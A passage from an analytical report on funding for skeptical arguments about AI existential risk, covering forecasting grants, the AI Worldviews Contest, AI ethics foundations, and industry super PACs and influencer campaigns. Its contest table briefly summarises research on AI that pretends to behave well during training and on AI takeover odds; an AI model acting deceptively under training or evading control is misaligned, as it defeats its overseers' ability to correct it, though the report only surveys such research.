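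However, Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe without extra effort at around 10%, and Paul Christiano thought AI reduced the expected value of the future by roughly the same amount. Both figures are higher than Carlsmith's original 5%, although Carlsmith counted only the years to 2070. Shah and Christiano were optimists only by the standards of the field. Adam Gleave was also unpersuaded by the traditional arguments but still thought safety research was worthwhile. He later co-founded FAR.AI, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund. The interviews therefore show that donors will pay people who doubt the usual reasons for worrying, provided they still want to do safety research.

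The fourth, the economist Robin Hanson, was a real skeptic. He expected human-level AI to take centuries and thought perhaps a hundred people should be paying attention to its dangers. He also worried that the field's thousands of enthusiastic supporters would predict doom so confidently that nobody would listen to a later, justified warning. He was a university professor and did not need the field's money.

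People worried about AI risk can honestly try to write the other side's case and still do it badly. AI Impacts later listed ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, with counterarguments to each. To the claim that more intelligent beings will dominate us, it replied that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not dominated them. One reader called the counterarguments "consistently bad" and suspected that the group had not been talking to good critics. The reader then offered better counterarguments, such as that today's AI models already understand human motives well because they learn from human writing.

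Epoch AI mostly publishes data, but its researchers have sometimes argued against fast forecasts. In 2025, Ege Erdil made the case there for timelines of several decades. That is skepticism about speed, and someone who expects AI to take 30 years may still think it dangerous. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces the record of a two-year Open Philanthropy grant of $4,132,488, or about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy did not cut off Epoch's funding after Erdil's argument, and Epoch received a far larger grant in 2026.

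### Prizes for changing the donors' minds

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk or of when advanced AI would arrive. It would pay for changes in either direction. The fund's collapse two months later ended the contest.

Open Philanthropy (2023) then announced its own AI Worldviews Contest as the "spiritual successor" to FTX's contest. It hoped its prizes, which it admitted were much smaller, would encourage people to publish the essays they had begun for FTX. It received 135 entries and divided $225,000 among six winners.

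| Authors | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its developers' control |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI that only pretends to be well behaved during training has less than a 1% chance of arising by default |
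| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events can supply a starting estimate of the chance of an AI takeover |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Estimates of AI risk should reflect how uncertain each of their inputs is |

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued from interest rates. People who expect to die or become much richer soon have little reason to save, so rates should rise if investors expect either. Rates were low, which the three took as a sign that investors expected neither. Pope, Wheaton and Cohen argued more directly that some part of the danger was smaller than people feared. But Wheaton discussed only one way AI could go wrong, and Cohen only one way of building it, so neither showed that the total risk was small. Bates used uncertainty about Carlsmith's premises to argue that we are more likely to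 live in a low-risk world than a single average suggests.

The judges' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Schukraft said the judges did not endorse every winning argument and sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. An Open Philanthropy employee said afterwards that the winners had not changed the judges' views very much. Some readers on Open Philanthropy's own side of the debate still complained that the list of winners made it look as though the funder was becoming less worried just when the problem was most urgent.

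### What the sums would buy

At $200,000 a year for a full-time writer, the grants and prizes would pay for the following amounts of work.

| Payment | Amount | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|
| FRI, from December 2022 | $6.3m | 32 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 | 1.1 |
| FRI's prize for the tournament, 2023 | $75,000 | 0.4 |
| FRI, 2025 | $10.1m | 50 |
| FRI's expert panel | $1.1m | 5 |
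| Epoch AI, 2025 | $4.1m | 21 |

Only the contest and the tournament prize explicitly rewarded challenges to the funder's views. They totalled $300,000, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023 and too little to fund one careful skeptical report with paid reviewers. The larger grants went to organisations that would have published high estimates just as readily if the forecasters had given them.

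A contest is also a poor way to pay for long work. The $225,000 averages $1,667 per entry, about two days' pay at the same rate. Most entrants got nothing, so people could afford to take part only if they had another income or had already done much of the thinking. FTX's top prize would have paid for seven and a half years of work, but a skeptic would have had to finish the essay before knowing whether anyone would pay for it. An 18-month salary would probably have produced more than another round of prizes.

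### The colleagues who feared for their funding

In late 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two existential risk researchers, published a paper criticising their field's methods. They objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which some of the field's most influential thinkers held, and argued for more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take. They went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and chose about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Cremer described publishing the paper as the most emotionally draining experience of their working lives, and said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it.

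Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the field already welcomed criticism, and then tried to stop them from publishing. Cremer said senior scholars were mainly afraid of offending important donors, and told her and Kemp in private that critics of the central figures of effective altruism might not get money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Other people thanked them but asked not to be named. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

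William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry to hear this and would be excited to fund thorough criticism of the movement's ideas. He invited anyone who wanted to write some to contact him. His offer counts against the view that donors would have punished the authors, but it can't bring back any papers that researchers had already dropped for fear of losing grants, even if that fear was mistaken.

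Cremer and Kemp supported the study of existential risk and wanted it done better, so their paper was not a skeptical argument about AI. They had challenged the movement's leaders and the power of its donors, which may well be riskier than estimating a low probability. FRI told Open Philanthropy that superforecasters disagreed with it about a probability, whereas Cremer wanted the big funding bodies broken up.

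### Who depended on the donors?

The people in these cases had different amounts to lose. Most of the superforecasters had no career in AI safety to protect, and Hanson had his university job. The anonymous professor who gave Carlsmith an estimate of about 0.001% was in a similar position. Their low estimates show that donors pay for and publish disagreement, but they are weak evidence of what someone would say if their salary, colleagues and next job all depended on the field. Thorstad's paper is better evidence because he worked at an institute that relied heavily on these donors. But he is only one person, and he worked in a philosophy department, where arguing against colleagues is part of the job.

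Public grant records also omit rejected applications. FRI and Epoch AI kept their funding, which rules out a policy of punishing every unwelcome result, but an analyst would need the rejected applications to find out whether skeptics are less likely to get a first grant. Open Philanthropy could help by publishing how many applicants proposed to argue that the risk is low, and how many of those it funded.

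The evidence for a selection effect is stronger. Open Philanthropy's staff suggested worried experts for the adversarial collaboration, and the tournament's experts were more than four times as likely as its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Even the optimists AI Impacts interviewed mostly worked on AI safety.

There is hardly any sign that the money influenced the paid forecasters. In the 2023 project, the skeptics ended 0.02 percentage points closer to the funder's side, and the worried experts ended five points further from it. The fear that Cremer described would not show up in these forecasts, because its effect is to keep papers from being published.

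## Do AI ethics foundations fund the skeptics?

Some of America's biggest foundations fund work on how AI affects workers, schools, artists and civil rights. They mostly don't fund the skeptics. Several groups they support have criticised the attention that extinction gets, but these critics focus on present harms and rarely argue that an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. The ten are the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Kapor, Lumina, Doris Duke and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. A study of catastrophic risk would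 fit most naturally under security, but the examples given there are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending.

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of the five areas. A member could therefore spend its whole share on schools or artists. The foundations describe the money as new investment, though outsiders can't easily tell which grants the foundations would have made anyway. Even if all of it is new, $100 million a year is less than a fifth of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

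The first shared grants came on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). According to Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title, ten organisations got $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the Council on Foreign Relations, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI. Data & Society, a research institute, got $3 million for a project, starting in public libraries, on how communities can have a say in how AI is built and used. The coalition set aside another $10 million for an open call.

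None of these grants is meant to find out whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The one to the Council on Foreign Relations, for policy ideas on "consequential AI issues", seems the most likely to touch on the question. But the members aren't opposed to work on AI risk, since Packard has also paid for international meetings of scientists on AI safety.

### Who funds the critics

DAIR has the best-documented funding of the critics' organisations. Timnit Gebru founded it in December 2021, a year after she lost her job at Google over a paper criticising large language models. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* names Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as its funders. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DAIR Institute* quotes a Washington Post report that these four funders and the Rockefeller Foundation gave DAIR $3.7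 million to start. Rockefeller's share was nearly $200,000, according to its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022). The Ford Foundation approved another $1.1 million of core support in August 2023.

Core support funds an organisation as a whole rather than a particular project. The MacArthur Foundation also gave DAIR flexible money for use "across all aspects of its operations". DAIR's staff could have used some of this money to write a long rebuttal of the AI risk argument if they had wanted to. Foundations that give on these terms influence what gets written mainly by choosing whom to support.

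Data & Society has the widest support. Its *Funder List*, covering 2013 to 2024, includes seven of Humanity AI's ten members, along with the Open Society Foundations, the Knight Foundation and the US National Science Foundation. Microsoft also appears in several of the early years, most recently in 2017.

AI Now's grant from Humanity AI funds research on accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government. AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker told reporters in 2023 that talk of extinction was a ghost story that distracted from the problems regulation needs to solve. AlgorithmWatch, which works mostly in Europe, is not among Humanity AI's first grantees, but it has published one of the more detailed statements of this group's views on long-term AI risk.

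### What the critics argue

A critic can dispute the AI risk argument, question the motives or money behind it, or say that it gets attention other issues deserve. Only the first makes the critic a skeptic. AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) does some of each.

| Part of the paper | Main claim | Kind of criticism |
|---|---|---|
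| Technological determinism | People wrongly treat superintelligence as inevitable | Partly disputes the argument, mostly attention |
| False precision | Probabilities of an AI disaster are opinions presented as measurements | Disputes the argument |
| Illusion of neutrality | Counting future generations lets extinction outweigh people's rights today | Attention |
| Narrative influence | The focus on extinction suits AI companies, and donors have bought access to politicians | Motives and money |
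| AlgorithmWatch's alternative | Work on elections, discrimination, data centres and workers' conditions | Attention |

The section on false precision has the strongest argument. The probability that a coin lands heads comes from many tosses, whereas the probability of human-level AI by some date comes from asking experts about something that has never happened. This is a fair objection to Carlsmith's 5%, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it can't support the view that catastrophe is very unlikely. A reader who accepts it should be unsure how large the danger is, and people often take precautions when they're unsure.

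The objection that AI risk arguments are deterministic is weaker, because most of them don't assume that anyone will build superintelligence. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the systems he feared would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, and many writers who worry about AI risk want governments to ban such systems.

The complaint about future generations is an objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Loi and colleagues point out that if you multiply a 1% chance of disaster by a nearly infinite number of future people, the result outweighs every present concern. But the AI risk argument doesn't depend on future people, because even a small chance of killing everyone alive now would be reason enough to worry. Under the ethics of rights and consent that Loi and colleagues prefer, it would also be wrong for a company to take such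 a chance without asking anyone.

Their evidence about money is mixed. They write that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research, but that was its total for all AI safety work up to 2024. They also report that its fellowship program placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. That is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what Katz advised or whether Heinrich changed his mind.

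Loi and colleagues also say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. They describe another route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and nobody can deal with an existential threat when it comes. They think this is about as plausible as the standard story of an AI with the wrong goals. If they're right, people who consider only misaligned AI underestimate the total danger.

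Gebru and Émile Torres wrote the best-known criticism of motives, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to the eugenics movement. Their one argument about the technology is that engineers can't properly test a system for safety when nobody has defined what it is for. Someone who wants to ban such systems could use the same argument.

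### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the clearest example of a long skeptical analysis with institutional backing. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University and not an AI ethics foundation, published it in April 2025 for a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton and Kapoor is a doctoral student there, so neither needed a donor who doubts AI risk.

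Kapoor has since become a senior fellow at Mozilla, whose foundation belongs to Humanity AI. This is the closest link between the coalition and a skeptical author, but his fellowship is not evidence that Mozilla paid for the essay.

The essay's main claim is that AI will change society gradually even if the technology improves quickly, because each stage between an invention and its effects has its own delays. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference list four stages: new methods, products, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and laws. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

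They also dispute two steps of the AI risk argument directly:

- **Runaway self-improvement.** An AI that redesigns itself would still face obstacles outside its own code, which better code can't remove.
- **Resistance to control.** People can keep AI under control without first giving it the right values, and doing so doesn't look especially hard or require a scientific breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves sustained self-improvement. Their claim about control matters most for the risk of extinction, because slow adoption offers little protection against a machine that acts on its own. They say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can accept one without the other.

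The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but not that it was safe to treat as an ordinary technology. A reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), concedes that the delays in AI's effect on jobs don't hold attackers back, because they can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt the technology. It predicts that AI-assisted hacking will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But it argues that governments should spend on defences, such as rewards for finding software flaws and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, before they restrict which models companies can release. It argues that restrictions would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones.

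This essay is about misuse and policy. It adds little to the case that people can keep control of advanced AI, which a worried reader would most want to see argued at length. The original essay was also brief on objections. In its note to readers, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they were stating a worldview and that answering every counterargument would make the paper several times longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label of AI skeptic and think AI matters, comparing it to electricity. They are skeptics in this report's sense because they consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and doubt the steps that would lead to a loss of control.

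The essay did unusually well, with three New York Times opinion pieces discussing it in depth within a month and further coverage in The Economist and The New Yorker. This success led its authors to change the focus of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, which had covered AI's present failings. In September 2025 they renamed it after the essay and said they would spend more of their time on AI's medium-term future. The newsletter's front page shows follow-ups from early 2026 on the reliability of AI agents and on legal services, and they planned to finish a book in late 2026 for publication in 2027.

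This complicates the motivation gap, because readers gave two skeptics a reason to continue that came from neither fear nor a donor. But they already had an established newsletter and a university behind them, so an unknown skeptic probably couldn't count on the same response. It also helped that the essay came out, by coincidence, two weeks after *AI 2027*, because commentators liked to contrast the two.

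Critics of the essay sometimes discuss motives as well. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens, 2026), a long reply from someone worried about superintelligence, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some of the readership, and the reply also criticises the essay's content.

In May 2026, the Knight Institute published another long essay criticizing superintelligence predictions, by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. According to the extract in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they compare some authors' writing about artificial general intelligence to alchemists' hopes for a substance that dissolves everything. This small free-speech institute has therefore done more for long skeptical writing than the first round of funding from a $500 million coalition.

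### Did fear of extinction take money from present harms?

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued in 2023 that calling hypothetical extinction more important than existing harms diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. Her organisation's funding is some evidence against the claim about resources. In 2021 Ford gave the League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a public warning about extinction, Ford gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's $1.1 million to DAIR came the same month.

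Two grants from one foundation can't settle the question. Foundations plan grants months ahead, and ChatGPT had made every kind of AI work easier to fund, so these groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, foundation pledges have also grown overall. Ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest in November 2023, and the Humanity AI commitment two years later was more than twice that.

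The two causes also draw mostly on different donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn would probably not have given their money to DAIR if they had never heard of AI risk, and Ford did not pay for *AI 2027*. There is no clear example of displacement, in which a foundation cuts its grants on discrimination to pay for work on extinction. Loi and colleagues looked at the jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising on 29 August 2025 and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. That is some evidence about two companies' hiring that week, but little evidence about where foundations put their money.

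There is better evidence on public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments in which people read apocalyptic warnings about AI. The University of Zurich, where they work, reports that participants stayed just as alert to present threats. According to Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, the 10,800 participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of apocalyptic scenarios. These experiments measured only public concern, and legislators with limited time for AI might still have to choose between the two subjects.

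### What one grant would pay for

AI ethics foundations have a reason to fund skeptics, but they don't seem to have acted on it. Some of their grantees claim that extinction from AI gets too much attention, and whether that is true depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance is 5%, the subject arguably deserves more attention than it gets, and if it is one in a million, nearly all the attention is wasted. These grantees therefore need someone to show that the danger is small, but most of them criticise motives or methods instead.

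Funding the skeptics wouldn't cost much. A long skeptical report with paid reviewers would cost about $535,000 on the estimate given earlier, only slightly more than each of the ten standard grants that Humanity AI made in May 2026. Its $10 million open call could pay for 18 such reports. A skeptic who applied would have to present the report as work on democracy or security, which would be fairly easy to justify if the aim is to help lawmakers decide which risks to take seriously.

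Some of the foundations' money may already support skeptical writing, since a flexible grant can pay for an essay that no grant record mentions. If 1% of Humanity AI's budget went to such writing, that would be $1 million a year, compared with a middle guess of $20 million for arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. The ethics foundations are wealthy and independent of the donors who fund AI risk work, and they support some of that work's fiercest critics. But judging by their grants and their grantees' publications, they have done very little to narrow the gap in skeptical argument.

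## Does the AI industry pay for doubt about AI risk?

People who worry about AI risk often respond to the complaint that nobody funds skeptics by saying that the AI industry does. They argue that regulation could cost the industry a great deal of money, and that a public that doubts the danger won't ask for regulation. The industry's political spending is large and well documented, and some of the online campaigns linked to it ridicule people who fear AI. There is much less evidence that companies have paid anyone to write a careful case against the AI risk argument.

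### Leading the Future and its rivals

Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in money and pledges. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million between them, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25 million (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants a federal law that would override (pre-empt) state laws on AI. Meta has its own super PAC, which works partly against state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

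Some published totals for Leading the Future are too high because they count pledges as donations. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* counts $50 million from Brockman, but the Brockmans withdrew the second half of that pledge after protests from OpenAI's staff. A spokesperson for Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whose name was public, said in October 2026 that he would not give again.

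The main opposing network, Public First, wants stricter regulation and opposes pre-emption. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, so money from the AI industry funded both sides.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50m; the Brockmans, $25m | Anthropic, at least $40m |
| Raised, as reported in September 2026 | $125m | $80m |
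| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54m | Over $63m, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Other counts of the spending are lower. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) put Leading the Future's total at $28.4 million. Late spending can't explain the whole difference, because the group spent only about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The higher figure probably covers more kinds of spending, such as the $2 million or more that went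 to Florida's governor's race.

Smaller safety groups also joined in. Guardrails Alliance, which opponents of the super PAC Leading the Future set up, spent $1.2 million against candidates that Leading the Future supported, and a new group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Anthropic barred the nonprofit in the Public First network from spending the company's gift on elections, but a gift that covers other costs leaves more of the other donors' money for campaign ads.

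Both networks spent much of their money on Bores's race for a seat in New York. Of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries, $21.3 million (42%) went to supporting or opposing him, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future's high success rate elsewhere is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent most of its general election money on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

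Leading the Future did not require the candidates it backed to be skeptical of AI risk or to oppose regulation. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Byron Donalds, who won in Florida with its help, came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, said that AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". If the group had wanted to spread doubt about AI risk, it would presumably have checked whether its candidates had such doubts.

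If Leading the Future's $54 million doesn't count as funding for skeptical writing, Public First's $63 million doesn't count as funding for the worried side's writing. Public First's money helped to elect the legislators behind AI laws in California and Colorado, but an ad for a candidate is not an argument that AI could cause human extinction.

### What the campaigns say

In December 2025, Leading the Future (2025) announced its first two candidate ads and described its aim as a national framework that would "create jobs for American workers" and protect families. The ad for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, did not mention AI. It called him a "Trump Conservative" who supported American technology investment "so we can defeat China". The ad against Bores claimed that his plan to have officials regulate AI would "crush innovation", "cost New York jobs" and "fail to keep people safe".

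The last of those claims is about whether a particular law works. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might well agree that a weak state law would not keep people safe, and might want a much stricter one.

Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, runs the online side of the campaign. It doesn't have to name its donors, but election records show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. Its campaigns, and others that journalists have linked to it or to the wider industry, are the best-documented attempts to change public opinion about AI.

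| Campaign | Evidence of who was behind it | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| Ads asking people to sign up as supporters | Google and Meta advertising data | Beat China, keep jobs at home |
| Paid TikTok videos | An offer to a journalist | Chinese AI threatens Americans |
| AI-written news site | Links to a consulting firm; Leading the Future blamed a vendor | Attacks on the industry's critics |
| "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer" accounts | Journalists' investigation | Ridicule of people who fear AI |
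| Influencers' posts on X | Shared tracking links; one post named Build American AI | Chip sales to China, "woke" AI, some attacks on "doomers" |

The sign-up ads collected more than 500,000 names, which the group called a grassroots movement. The ads cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or roughly a dollar a name, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions about the ads. Transformer also criticised Public First Action for presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

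The TikTok campaign became public because a marketing agency offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she wrote about it for WIRED in May 2026. The newsletter Obsolete reports that agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a single video. Early posts praised American AI within ordinary lifestyle content, and later ones were supposed to warn about China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The suggested scripts had creators talk about the technology race while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they didn't want to make that kind of content political.

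These messages don't fit well with the idea that the industry is trying to make people relax about AI. Telling viewers that Chinese AI threatens their jobs, data and safety implies that AI is powerful and dangerous in the wrong hands. The campaign wants America to respond by building AI faster, which many people worried about AI risk consider the most dangerous policy available.

### The attacks on "doomers"

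The material that most resembles paid doubt has the weakest evidence of who paid for it. In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described a site called The Wire by Acutus. A reporter named Michael Chen had emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode for comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee, but no reporter of that name seemed to be publicly connected to the site. The site's articles were AI-generated, and some attacked critics of the industry. Model Republic found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works on Leading the Future's operation.

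The super PAC Leading the Future denied knowing about the site or using it, but acknowledged that one of its vendors appeared to have used it. It said it had ended the vendor's contract.

In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link two opposing meme accounts to Build American AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It posted generic jokes until October 2025, when it began to post constantly about AI and to argue with the other account, "Jonathan Doomer", which presented itself as a man who had quit his job to warn the world. Both accounts started posting about AI on the same day, though the timing would not prove much by itself.

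If they are right, industry money also paid for some of the writing that warns about AI risk. Two weeks before an attack on Altman's property, the "Jonathan Doomer" account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". The post contained no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but a reader who took the account as genuine might have concluded that people who warn about AI are dangerous.

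Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, makes the broadest allegation. It reports that more than 80 influencers on X were "likely" paid through the marketing firm Urban Legend to promote at least two dozen batches of AI-related articles. The investigators found that shortened links in the posts passed through the same tracking address, which they tied to the firm. Most of the posts carried no sign that they were advertising. Urban Legend declined to comment.

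The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about chips and China. Some of the promoted articles attacked "AI doomers", while three were cautious about AI or favoured safety measures. The tracking links are good evidence that the posts were part of a commercial operation, but weaker evidence of who the customer was, since only one post was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI.

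Most of these findings come from one organisation critical of the industry, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that publishes Model Republic. Tyler Johnston, who belongs to the group, wrote the report on the news site and worked with Lorenz on the meme accounts. The group gives its evidence in some detail, but other journalists have not yet confirmed all of it.

Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, often uses his own account to put influential critics of AI in a bad light, according to Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. Its example dates from the week Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online discussion called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation".

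These campaigns discourage people from taking AI risk seriously, so the industry's critics have a point. A person who sees "doomers" mocked every day may conclude that their argument is silly. But mockery contains no argument that a careful reader could check. It also hurts serious skeptics, whose work can look like part of the same campaign.

### Did OpenAI pay?

OpenAI says it has no corporate connection with Leading the Future or Build American AI and has given them no money. It describes the Brockmans' donation as personal. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says the group wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

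Obsolete has collected evidence linking OpenAI to the super PAC Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set up the super PAC, though he says he is not involved in running it. In June 2026, Leamer referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, and OpenAI again denied being one. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, says congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's.

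Whether OpenAI gave money directly matters when judging its honesty about regulation, but less when judging the charge that the industry funds doubt, because nobody disputes that OpenAI's president and one of its investors funded Leading the Future.

### Grants, salaries and universities

A clear case of paid doubt would be a company or investor commissioning a long report that concludes AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The campaigns above instead involve ads, videos, memes and short articles. The best-known long skeptical texts have had other support. Columbia's Knight Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, and David Thorstad wrote his paper against runaway self-improvement at an institute that relied on effective altruist donors. Andreessen's essays are the main exception because he has a large financial interest in AI, but he wrote them himself.

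AI companies employ some skeptics of AI risk. Yann LeCun, one of the most cited AI researchers, publicly dismissed fears of human extinction during his years as Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg brought LeCun to a meeting with Elon Musk in 2014 to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving into AI. This is fairly direct evidence of the motive that people worried about AI risk suspect. But it doesn't show that LeCun's salary affected his opinion, and OpenAI and Anthropic have employed many people who think AI might kill everyone.

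University funding is another possible channel of influence. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

A professor who depends on such a company might avoid research that embarrasses it, whether the subject is biased software or loss of control. The study can't show that this influence occurred, because it records who received money, and a professor's conclusions might have been the same without the money. The study was also mainly about the ethics of present-day AI. Companies now fund research by people worried about AI risk as well, for example through the UK's Alignment Project.

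Companies may also have paid for skeptical analysis that nobody has traced to them. A think tank can accept a general gift from a technology firm and then publish a report that dismisses extinction from AI as science fiction. If the gift appeared in the public record at all, it would be listed as support for the organisation rather than for the report. Finding out how often this happens would require donor lists and grant agreements.

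Cost can't be what stops the AI industry from funding skeptical reports about AI risk. A long report with paid reviewers costs about $535,000. Build American AI spent roughly that much on sign-up ads, and the super PAC Leading the Future spent enough on elections to pay for about 100 such reports. The middle guess for spending on arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe is $20 million a year, and Leading the Future could have matched that by redirecting a little more than a third of its election spending.

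The industry probably has better uses for its money than skeptical writing about AI risk, such as supporting sympathetic members of Congress. They may well vote on pre-emption, and they can help block or weaken a bill without holding any view about superintelligence. Hunt pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A company that paid for a skeptical report would also damage it, because opponents would talk about the company instead of the argument. Skeptics with a reputation to protect might turn the money down for that reason.

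### The opposite charge

Other critics accuse the industry of exaggerating the danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Most industries threatened with regulation have demanded more research into whether their products do harm, as the tobacco companies did. He argues that AI companies instead talk about speculative future disasters, which makes present problems look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

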